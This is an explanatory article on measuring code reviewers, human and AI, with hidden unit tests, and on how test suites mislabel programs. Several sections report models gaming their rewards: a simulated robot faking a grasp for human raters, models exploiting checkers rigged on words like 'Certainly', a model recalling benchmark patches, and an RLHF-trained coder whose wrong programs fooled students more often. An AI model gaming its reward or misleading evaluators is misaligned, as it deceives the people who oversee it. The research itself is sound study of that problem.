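# Testing code reviewers with subtly buggy programs and hidden unit tests

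## How hidden tests expose a reviewer's mistakes

Code review is the practice of reading a program before anyone relies on it and deciding whether it does what it should. The reviewer used to be another programmer, but now it is often a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Language models also frequently write the programs under review. Researchers can use hidden tests to measure how good these reviewers are. They show the reviewer a program, record its verdict, and then run the program against tests the reviewer never saw. If the verdict doesn't match the test results, the reviewer has made a mistake, unless the tests themselves are wrong.

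The reviewer reads a problem statement, which describes in plain language what a program should do, then reads the program and judges whether it is correct. In some experiments, the reviewer may also run the program on a few inputs. Hidden unit tests then determine whether the program is correct, and so whether the reviewer was right. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must return for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their own. The study counted a program as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

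### A worked example

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. "Distinct" means repeats count once, so the answer for [5, 5, 4] is 4. A programmer submits a program that sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the second-to-last element.

| Input | Sorted list | Program returns | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | pass |
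| [5, 4, 4] | [4, 4, 5] | 4 | 4 | pass |
| [5, 5, 4] | [4, 5, 5] | 5 | 4 | fail |

A reviewer who tries [3, 1, 2] sees the right answer and may well approve the program. A more careful reviewer might notice the word "distinct" and try a list with a repeated value, but [5, 4, 4] also gives the right answer. The bug appears only when the largest value is repeated. If the hidden tests include [5, 5, 4], the program fails and the approval counts as a mistake.

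Hidden tests can expose a reviewer's mistakes without the help of a better code reader. Someone writes down inputs and their correct answers in advance, and a computer runs the program and compares its output with those answers. A single failed test proves that the program is wrong, provided the expected answer is right, but passing every test shows only that none of the chosen inputs triggered a fault.

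### Counting the mistakes

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistakes. The *false approval rate* is the share of incorrect programs that the reviewer accepts. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs that the reviewer rejects. The *catch rate* is the share of incorrect programs that the reviewer rejects, which equals 100% minus the false approval rate when every verdict is yes or no.

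In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 400 fail the hidden tests. The reviewer approves 120 of those 400 and rejects 120 of the 600 that pass.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Incorrect programs | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| All programs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The reviewer approved 60% of the 1,000 programs, and 60% are correct, but 240 of its verdicts are wrong. It approved 120 of the 400 buggy programs, a false approval rate of 30%, so one in five of the approved programs does not work. It also rejected 120 of the 600 correct programs, a false rejection rate of 20%. The two percentages match only because the reviewer made equal numbers of each kind of mistake, so comparing them alone would not reveal any errors.

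The approval rate is just as poor a guide to change over time. Write *c* for the share of programs that are correct, *f* for the false approval rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. Then

approval rate = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*f*

and approval can rise because the programs got better (*c* went up) or because the wrong ones became harder to recognise (*f* went up). If the reviewer in the table started to accept 220 of the 400 wrong programs instead of 120, approval would climb from 60% to 70% without a single additional program working. Nobody could tell this from real progress without an answer key, which is why Wen and colleagues report correctness, approval and false approvals as separate quantities.

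A high catch rate proves little by itself either, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect, as Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to judge code that describes computer circuits. One of them, GPT-4.1, accepted only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

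The harm from each type of error depends on the share of programs that are wrong. The next table varies that share and keeps the reviewer's error rates fixed at 30% false approvals and 20% false rejections.

| Wrong programs per 1,000 | Approved in total | Share of approvals that are wrong programs | Share of rejections that are correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 750 | 4% | 72% |
| 400 | 600 | 20% | 30% |
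| 800 | 400 | 60% | 7% |

Nearly three out of four of this reviewer's alarms are false when the programmer is good, and most of the programs the reviewer approves are broken when the programmer is bad. Two error rates, the share of correct programs flagged and the share of faulty programs approved, therefore describe the reviewer better than any overall percentage. These rates can still vary with the programs, and a reviewer who approves 30% of one batch of faulty programs may approve far more of a batch with subtler faults.

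"False positive" can mean different things in different papers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) and Wen and colleagues use it for the approval of a wrong program. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive finding, so a false positive would be the rejection of a correct program. Some experiments also allow a third verdict. Guo and colleagues let the reviewer answer "uncertain" and keep those cases in the denominator, so their catch rate and false approval rate can add up to less than 100%.

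### Random and systematic error

Two reviewers with the same error rates can differ in whether their errors are random or systematic, and the difference matters a great deal. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for automatic checkers, but it applies to any reviewer. An error is *random* if the chance of a wrong verdict depends on nothing about the problem or the program except whether the program is correct. A tired reviewer who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes random errors. An error is *systematic* if it depends on what is in the program. A reviewer who never considers lists in which the largest value repeats will approve the faulty program above every time.

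More reviewers cure random error. Let three reviewers each be wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, and go with the majority. The vote is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

That is 10.4%, about half the individual rate. With five such reviewers the rate falls to 5.8%, and with nine to 2.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, rests on the same reasoning. It holds that if independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority verdict becomes more reliable as their number grows and approaches certainty.

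The theorem applies only if reviewers err independently, and reviewers who share a blind spot do not. If the same 20% of programs fool every reviewer, a majority vote is wrong 20% of the time, however large the panel. In a more realistic mixed case, 10% of programs fool everybody, and each reviewer errs independently on one in nine of the rest, which brings the individual error rate to 20%. A majority vote is then wrong 13.1% of the time with three reviewers and 10.1% with nine, and adding more reviewers can never bring the rate below 10%.

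Reviewers who never speak to one another can still share blind spots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes that do not influence each other may still have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same training in method, and that these usually make people err together. The same problem affects a scheme for reliable software in which several people write the same program separately and the results are put to a vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of this scheme, in which the programs failed at the same time significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few categories of fault, mostly in particular geometric calculations the task required, accounted for most of these simultaneous failures.

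Language models show the same pattern, and strongly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven model families. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of "effective" votes:

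9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, judges with that correlation would never be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones, however many were added. The questions were not about programming, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may come from judges reading an ambiguous sentence the same way. But nothing suggests that picking stronger models would solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Asking a single model repeatedly is even worse. When Mahmud collected five verdicts on each circuit design from the same model, all five agreed for 93 to 94% of the designs, and majority voting brought no improvement.

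*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a panel of judges cannot detect an error they all share from their scores alone. If each score is the true quality of the answer plus that judge's error, then lowering the true quality and raising every judge's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Agreement among the judges is therefore equally consistent with all of them being right and with all of them making the same error. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases, and for programs, hidden tests provide that evidence.

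### When verdicts become rewards

A reviewer's blind spot does limited damage if the reviewer only sorts existing programs, but it is more serious if developers use the verdicts to train the system that writes the programs.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, bases its rewards on people's judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

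The score used in training is thus a *proxy reward*, an automatic stand-in for what the developers care about. Wen and colleagues separate three levels: whether the program is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and whether the automatic score is high. Weaknesses at one level carry over to the next. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of fault, a reward model trained on their ratings will tend to overlook it too.

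An early example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and chose the better clip. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. Every evaluator saw the scene from the same camera, so more evaluators would not have helped. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth visible. Lambert calls the general phenomenon over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality first improves and then declines.

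The reviewer from the first table shows why the pattern of errors matters. Suppose each approval gives a program one point. If the errors are random, a wrong program receives 0.3 points on average and a correct one 0.8. The difference is 0.5, which is 1 minus the two error rates, so training still favors correct programs, but about half as strongly as it would with an error-free reviewer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, uses this quantity to describe how random errors weaken the signal.

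Now suppose the reviewer makes the same 120 false approvals by approving every wrong program that has some feature and rejecting every wrong program that lacks it. The false approval rate is still 30%, but a wrong program with the feature now always receives a full point, more than the 0.8 that a correct program receives on average. Training will favour the feature, and the false approval rate will rise as such programs become more common.

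Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained small models on sums with decimal numbers, using a checker rigged in various ways. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final performance. The same was true when the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in one particular format, since the model learned to avoid that format. But when the checker approved any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a checker that wasn't rigged.

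This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lower the final result when the training budget is fixed, and that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random. A systematic false approval does harm only if the model happens to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Still, the false approval rate measured before training poorly predicts the effect of training. It matters more which wrong programs the reviewer approves and whether a model could learn to write more of them.

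### Where the flawed programs come from

An experiment on reviewers needs wrong programs, which researchers can get from several sources. A *natural bug* is a fault that the author, human or model, made without being asked to, like forgetting about repeats in the example above. An *inserted bug* is one that somebody adds deliberately, for instance by deleting the line that removes duplicates, so its place and nature are known from the start. A *mutant* is a copy of a correct program that a tool has changed in one place, say by turning a "less than" into a "greater than". A *backdoored program* behaves correctly except on a rare input or condition chosen by whoever planted the fault, such as a list containing the number 7,319. *Programs shaped by training* are written by a model that was rewarded for gaining a reviewer's approval, or a proxy of it, so their faults may be the ones that reviewers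 miss.

A reviewer's results on bugs from one source may not hold for bugs from another. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) notes that its natural bugs were typically easier for people to spot than its inserted ones, because a natural bug entered the collection only if a person had already caught it. The inserted bugs were also more severe, but they were not mistakes a model had made by itself. Mutants can be easier to catch than real faults. On the same 42 circuit designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 mutants, perhaps because a mutant has one visibly odd symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks right throughout.

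### Why researchers use code

The same questions arise for essays, legal advice and scientific claims, but answer keys for these are harder to produce. For the reading-comprehension half of their study, Wen and colleagues used a dataset in which three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled each answer. These people are also reviewers, though slower, and they may share the blind spots of the reviewers they are meant to check.

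A researcher can determine whether a program is correct by running it against hidden tests. Once the tests exist, this takes very little effort, works the same way for ten programs or ten thousand, and does not rely on the judgment of the reviewer or anyone who thinks like the reviewer. Researchers can also show a reviewer a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, as Mahmud did with 114 matched pairs, and so measure on the same problems how often the reviewer accepts wrong solutions and rejects right ones.

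McAleese and colleagues argue that RLHF is limited by people's ability to evaluate a model's output, and that even experienced experts will eventually be unable to do this reliably. Researchers can simulate that situation today with code by limiting a reviewer's time and withholding the tests, while using those tests to determine which programs work. However, a wrong or missing test can mislabel a program and make the reviewer's score inaccurate.

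## How far hidden tests can be trusted

A missing test can let a buggy program pass, and a test that checks for something the problem statement doesn't require can make a correct program fail. Researchers have audited several of the test collections used to label programs in experiments on reviewers, and found many errors of both kinds.

### Buggy programs that pass

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that writes programs for coding contests, gives early estimates of how far hidden tests can be trusted in three datasets. APPS is a collection of programming problems that Wen and colleagues later used for their experiment on human reviewers. The problems in HumanEval require short functions. CodeContests, which the AlphaCode team assembled, takes its evaluation problems from the contest site Codeforces. For each dataset,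 the team picked 50 problems for which one of its models had written a program that passed every test, and read one such program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after repair | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

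The original CodeContests tests had gaps partly because Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full. Li and colleagues made new inputs by flipping bits, slightly raising or lowering integers, and swapping characters in existing ones. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. For each problem, they stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time.

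They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output, so some of the fall from 62% to 4% may come from discarding badly tested problems. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%. The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs, which matters if an experiment counts those as incorrect.

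These percentages are shares of the programs that *passed*, so they depend on who wrote the programs as well as on the tests. Suppose a set of tests catches 95% of wrong programs. If a good programmer submits 600 correct programs and 400 wrong ones, 20 wrong ones pass, making up about 3% of all passes. If a poor programmer submits 10 correct programs and 990 wrong ones, about 50 wrong ones pass, making up 83%. The AlphaCode figures are closer to the second case, because the team drew 10,000 attempts per APPS problem, and a million per CodeContests problem, from one of its smaller models. A better program-writer should produce a smaller share of false passes on the same APPS tests.

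Contest organisers know that their tests have gaps. Codeforces awards points to contestants who "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it after it has passed the site's tests. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) counts 393,382 successful hacks among about a million attempts. It also describes a 2023 study of another contest site, AtCoder, in which randomly generated inputs exposed errors in accepted programs for 43.1% of 939 problems.

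### The AtCoder audit of August 2026

When a program fails a test built from a random input, either the program or the test may be wrong. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed their audit of AtCoder around this uncertainty in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*.

The audit covered 106 problems and, for each, the first 200 accepted C++ programs (or all of them, if there were fewer), 20,375 in total. Five coding agents, language models that can run commands and edit files, then wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. Each agent saw the problem statement and one accepted human solution, but not AtCoder's tests, its verdicts or the programs under audit, so it could not tailor an input to a particular program's weakness.

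A program's failure on one of these inputs counted only if the input passed two further checks. First, a majority of eight accepted human solutions, one of which the agent had seen, had to agree on the expected output. Second, the input had to be legal. If a problem statement says that a network has no loops, a program's failure on a network with a loop is not a bug. Using only the problem statement, a language model wrote a validator for each problem, a small program that accepts or rejects inputs. The researchers used a validator only if it accepted every official AtCoder input and rejected an empty input.

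The main results come from OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4. The count shrank as the researchers checked it:

| Step | Programs remaining |
|---|---|
| Codex's inputs showed a wrong answer or crash that the official tests had not | 746 |
| Remove programs that the official tests caught as too slow | 736 |
| Remove failures that did not repeat reliably | 729 |
| Remove 125 where a larger vote overruled the eight solutions | 604 |
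| Remove 15 that differed only by rounding | 589 |

After the larger vote, the researchers withdrew 125 programs, 123 of them from a single problem. The eight reference solutions to that problem had agreed on a wrong answer, and most of the full pool of 200 accepted programs disagreed with them. If the researchers had relied on the eight alone, more than a sixth of their findings would have been correct programs reported as buggy.

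The remaining 589 programs are 2.9% of those audited and cover 74 of the 106 problems. New solvers, written independently for each problem, later reproduced all the expected outputs. Tiny inputs are enough to expose some of the missed bugs. One program, which looks for repeated stretches of text, outputs 0 instead of 1 for the string "aa". Another, given the number 3, outputs 3 instead of 2.

The other four agents each found between 514 and 597 buggy programs, and all five together found 906, or 4.4%. The legality check removed another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs. One of the researchers checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none. The agents cannot have found every bug, so 906 is a minimum for this sample. The sample contains only the first 200 accepted programs per problem, which may not resemble the rest.

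AtCoder's own tests did slightly better than the agents' tests on the bugs they were built to catch. Among 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, its tests exposed a wrong answer or crash in 93.6%, the agents' tests in 91.9% to 93.2%, and random inputs in 82.7%. AtCoder's tests scored below 100% mainly because the researchers didn't count a timeout as catching a bug. The agents' tests are therefore a useful addition to AtCoder's tests but a poor replacement for them.

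### Correct programs that fail

Contest problems specify the output exactly, so a test is fairly unlikely to reject a correct program. Changes to real software leave the programmer more freedom. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a user's description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a patch (a set of code changes) that fixes the problem. The hidden tests are mostly ones the project's developers wrote for their own fix, so they may check details of that fix that no one else could guess.

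In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with faulty tests or descriptions from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified, which has since supplied labels for experiments on reviewers of AI-written patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of these tasks.

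That figure applies to the 138 tasks that models often failed, not all 500. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set, if the 362 unexamined tasks are all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Because the auditors chose tasks that models often failed, they were more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, which make tasks look solved and so keep them out of the audit.

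In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, the patch must make a code-diagram tool in the pylint project read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a working patch that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems in one patch, but the SWE-bench task description covers only one of them, while the tests check all three.

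A model can pass tests like these if it remembers the original patch from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentions that option and the software version that introduced it. Two equally good patches can therefore receive opposite labels because only one author knew the name the tests require.

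OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The next day, *swe bench pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it and described tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. One task is to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another, the developers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark kept their original tests. One test applies the check to the number 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. A correct program returns true, but the test expects false, so it fails correct programs and passes programs with the developers' bug.

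OpenAI later reached much the same view in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions omitted or contradicted what the tests required, and some tests covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

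The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so these models must have passed some of the broken ones. The tests for those tasks may be too lenient, or the models may have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

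### What wrong labels do to a reviewer's score

The reviewer in the earlier example approves 30% of incorrect programs and 80% of correct ones. If 10% of the programs that fail the tests are actually correct, then 1,000 failing programs include 900 incorrect ones, of which the reviewer approves 270, and 100 correct ones, of which the reviewer approves 80. The experimenter treats all 1,000 as incorrect, counts 350 approvals, and reports a false approval rate of 35%, although the true rate is 30%.

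Suppose that 5% of the programs that pass the tests are buggy, which is close to the minimum in the AtCoder sample. Out of 1,000 passing programs, the reviewer rejects 190 of the 950 correct ones and 35 of the 50 buggy ones. The measured false rejection rate is 22.5%, against a true rate of 20%, because the experimenter counts all 225 rejections as mistakes, including the 35 in which the reviewer caught bugs that the tests had missed.

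In general, let *f* be the true false approval rate and *r* the true false rejection rate. Let *a* be the share of test-failing programs that are correct, and *b* the share of test-passing programs that are buggy. Then

measured false approval rate = *f* + *a*(1 − *f* − *r*)

measured false rejection rate = *r* + *b*(1 − *f* − *r*)

The factor 1 − *f* − *r* is the same gap in approval rates that set the strength of the training signal earlier. It is 0 for a reviewer who guesses and 1 for a perfect one, so wrong labels distort the scores of good reviewers most. With *a* = 10% and *b* = 5%, a reviewer who never errs would appear to approve 10% of incorrect programs and reject 5% of correct ones. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, so an experimenter who has estimates of *a* and *b* can recover the true gap by division. For a reviewer with a measured gap of 1 −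 0.35 − 0.225 = 0.425, dividing by 0.85 gives a true gap of 0.5.

This correction assumes that the reviewer treats mislabelled programs like any others, which is often doubtful. A bug that the tests miss may well be one that the reviewer also misses. Suppose 400 programs fail the tests and 600 pass, all 400 failures are incorrect, and 30 of the passing programs contain bugs so subtle that the reviewer approves every one. If the reviewer also approves 120 of the 400, the measured false approval rate is 30%, but the true rate is 150 out of 430, or about 35%. The measured rate is too low because the programs with the subtlest bugs are counted as correct.

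### Better labels, and the errors they leave

Adding tests can catch more bugs, but the choice of inputs matters more than their number. Xie and colleagues compared several ways of generating test inputs on 41 recent Codeforces problems, using 63 model-written programs that passed the published examples but contained confirmed bugs. With up to 50 inputs per problem, a coding agent's tests caught 95.2% of these programs. A reconstruction of the AlphaCode team's method of altering existing inputs caught 50.5%, though it had only the published examples to alter, and random inputs caught 45.3%. At least one method in the comparison caught each of the 63 programs, so even the best figure doesn't account for bugs that all the methods miss.

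Generated inputs are especially bad at finding logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule of its own design without necessarily crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs in widely used software. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, found none of them by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. When told which rule each program was supposed to obey, it found one. When it read and investigated the code instead, it found 11 without being told the rule and 20 with it. Extra tests also do little to expose a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to try.

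Comparing a program with several reference solutions helps establish the right output for each new input. A single reference solution would have confirmed only 92.5% of the 589 AtCoder findings, while three would have confirmed them all. But reference solutions can share an error, as eight did on one AtCoder problem. Taking a majority vote among model-written programs is no safer. In the Codeforces comparison, a panel of these programs outvoted the human solutions on 15 inputs. The researchers judged the human answer correct every time and confirmed 13 of the 15 by exhaustive calculation.

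Tests that reject valid alternatives need a different fix, because adding more tests only makes the suite stricter. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates security tests that check whether an attack succeeds, not how the program stops it. For example, if an attacker could insert a script into a web page, the test checks for a script that would run and accepts any method of disarming it, whereas a developer's own test might require one exact string of harmless text. On tasks that already had human-written security tests, the generated tests cut the rate of wrongly failed secure programs by 83%, though they can still miss attacks they don't include.

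People can settle the remaining disputes by hand, but this is expensive and they can still be wrong. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 of its 500 tasks were faulty. If experts check only the programs on which the reviewer and the tests disagree, the reviewer's score can only rise, because each label they correct turns a recorded mistake into a correct verdict. They will also miss cases where the reviewer and the tests are both wrong, unless they check a random sample of the programs on which the two agree.

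A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no one has tried. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks every step of an argument that the program always satisfies it. Such proofs used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

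РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, reports that Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and then proved that 239 entry points (the places where other software calls a library) would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find one of the bugs, in an image decoder, because it appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

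The guarantee covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. These proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one family of processors, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They also show only that a program won't crash, which is much weaker than showing that it is correct. The faulty program from the worked example returns 5 as the second-largest distinct value in [5, 5, 4], but it never crashes on a list of two or more numbers, so it could still be proved safe.

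To rule that bug out, the specification would have to define the answer as the largest value strictly below the maximum. An author who forgot about repeated values when writing the tests could forget them again when writing the specification, and the computer would then certify the faulty program. Metz's *Cyber Defence*, an article on companies that build such tools, similarly says that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

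A proof also depends on software it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version, written in the proof language Lean, of the common compression library zlib. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the verified program runs on.

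## Programs trained to pass a reviewer's simple checks

A program that fails on difficult inputs can still win approval from a reviewer who tries only easy ones. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model for passing two easy tests per problem and then asking students to judge its programs. The students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. A second team later examined the experiment's code and found faults in the training set-up, and some parts of the result depend on those faults much more than others.

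### A reward modelled on how people check programs

Wen and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a reward model, because no collection of human ratings for programs was large enough to train one. They first ran a pilot study to see how their reviewers worked. The reviewers relied heavily on running the programs, but they wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average and kept the inputs simple, avoiding large numbers, for example.

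The reward rule imitates this habit. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted how many of the programs the model had written before the training passed each test, and treated the tests that the most programs passed as the simplest. Problems had about 34 tests on average, so about 32 of them did not affect the reward.

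The researchers later used the correlation coefficient to measure how closely the rule matched their reviewers' verdicts. The coefficient is 0 for two unrelated sets of verdicts and 1 for two identical ones.

| Compared with a reviewer's verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another reviewer's verdict | 0.63 |
| Passing the two simplest tests | 0.59 |
| Passing all the hidden tests | 0.49 |

If reviewers and the two-test rule each approved half of the programs, and half were correct, these correlations would mean that a reviewer's verdict matched a second reviewer's on about 82% of programs, the two-test rule's on about 80%, and the program's actual correctness on about 75%. The two-test rule predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as a second reviewer did, and better than whether the program was correct.

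The model received no human verdicts during training. People influenced the reward only through the pilot study, and they judged the finished programs at the end. The programming experiment therefore imitates RLHF, with a fixed rule in place of the reward model.

The researchers started from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small, openly available model for writing code. They first trained it to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems, producing the *starting model*. They then trained it further on 2,165 problems with the two-test reward, producing the *trained model*. For this second step they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that keeps each adjustment to the model small.

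### Ten students, ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues hired 20 reviewers, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, and had each judge ten practice Python programs. They then dismissed ten reviewers, some for cheating by submitting answers that read like ChatGPT's and others for being very careless, for instance by typing a test in the wrong format and blaming the program when it failed.

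Reviewers had up to ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. The web page blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. No reviewer saw the same problem twice or knew whether a program came from the starting model or the trained one.

Reviewers chose one of five answers, from "wrong (100%)" through "unsure" to "correct (100%)". The researchers counted only the two "correct" answers as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The pay depended on the answer:

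| Answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

These amounts favored confident answers. A reviewer with probability *p* of being right can expect to earn 1 + 8*p* dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2*p* by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever *p* is above one in six, so even a reviewer guessing by coin toss would expect to earn the most by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. But the scheme paid the same for approvals and rejections, so it gave reviewers no reason to prefer either.

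The sample contained 250 problems, with one program from each model for every problem. The researchers drew 200 problems from those that both models had solved or both had failed, balancing the two kinds, and 50 from those that only one model had solved. They then weighted the results to match how often each case occurs.

The false approval rate covers only problems that both models got wrong. Without this restriction, the comparison could mislead if training had fixed the programs for the easy problems. The remaining wrong programs would be for harder problems, and reviewers might approve more of them only because harder problems are harder to check.

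### What the students approved

After training, the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The false approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and the share of all verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

That last increase is 14.4 points, almost exactly the same as the rise in approval. If the share of correct programs stays the same, approving one more wrong program raises both approval and error, while rejecting one more correct program raises error but lowers approval. Since the two figures rose by about the same amount, nearly all of the net increase in mistakes must have come from students approving wrong programs, and they did not become noticeably more likely to reject correct ones.

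Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 seconds for the starting model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. Both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so many reviewers probably ran out of time. The experiment did not test whether half an hour per program would have helped or whether more skilled reviewers would have done better.

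The students often had doubts about the programs they wrongly approved. They gave most of the additional false approvals with 75% confidence, whereas in the reading-comprehension half of the study they gave many with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students knew the problems were difficult and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

With only ten reviewers, the size of the effect is uncertain. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. A statistical test of the average increase gave *p* = 0.049, just under the customary limit of 0.05. If the training made no difference, an effect at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty. A cruder test, based only on the direction of each reviewer's change, gives a stronger result. If the training made no difference, nine or more of the ten reviewers would change in the same direction only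 about 2% of the time.

Both tests concern the overall error rate. The false approval rates come from roughly 100 of the 200 problems, those on which both models failed. If the verdicts are independent, the true rise in the false approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 32 percentage points.

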